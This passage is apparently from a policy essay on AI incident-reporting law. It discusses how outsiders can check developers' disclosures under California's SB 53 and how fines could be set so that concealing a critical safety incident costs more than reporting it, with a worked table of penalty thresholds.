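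The Midas Project could make these accusations because anyone can compare a published promise with a published safety document. Nobody outside the company can check for a missing incident report this way, since both the incident and the report may be confidential. The group's work is good evidence that a small nonprofit can monitor publication duties, but it gives little reason to expect one to notice a hidden incident.

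To give outsiders something to check, a legislature could require each large developer to publish a statement every three months, signed by a senior executive, giving the number of critical safety incidents it had reported, even if that number was zero. A developer that hid an incident would then have to make a false public statement, which an employee who knew about the incident could recognize as false. The statement wouldn't reveal how any attack worked.

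### Penalties and candor

Harsh penalties could make developers less open. A company that expects a large fine whenever something goes wrong might keep fewer records, send every internal discussion through its lawyers, or avoid looking for problems. Officials could then learn less than they would under a law with lighter penalties.

A legislature can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident. SB 53 fines developers for not reporting an incident and has no fine for the incident itself. But it also fines them for not following their own safety frameworks, and an honest report might reveal that they hadn't.

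Suppose a developer skips a safety check that its framework requires, loses control of a model, and someone is hurt. Assume the state fines developers $1 million for breaking their framework and another $1 million for not reporting an incident. The developer pays $1 million if it reports the incident, and $2 million if it hides the incident and the state finds out. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 50 percent.

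The next table shows how that changes if the state raises the fine for concealment to the $10 million in the earlier bill, or cuts the framework fine to $100,000 for developers that report on time.

| Rule | Fine after an honest report | Total fine if caught hiding it | Chance above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current maximum fines | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 50% |
| Concealment fine raised to $10 million | $1,000,000 | $11,000,000 | 9% |
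| Framework fine cut for honest reports | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | 5% |

The discount encourages reporting slightly more than the larger fine does, and it costs honest developers less. But it weakens the penalty for ignoring a safety framework, even though that violation may have caused the injury. A legislature could limit the discount to a developer's first such violation, or combine a smaller discount with a higher fine for concealment.

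The WARN Act's good-faith rule is also useful for AI incident reporting. A developer that made a reasonable mistake about whether an incident qualified should pay a smaller penalty than one that knew it qualified and did not report it. The developer should have to prove its good faith with records from the time, such as a written explanation of why it decided not to report.

Developers that discover an old incident also need a reason to report it. If a late report only serves as proof of a violation, a company that has missed the deadline may stay silent. The law could reduce the fine for developers that report before officials or journalists ask about the incident, and the reduction could shrink with each week of delay.

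None of these incentives affects a developer that avoids discovering incidents, because SB 53's deadline starts only at discovery. A higher fine for concealment could even make it more tempting not to look. Lawmakers would have to pair the fine with a duty to monitor models during testing, and the penalty for neglecting that duty should be at least as large as the penalty for hiding what the monitoring finds.
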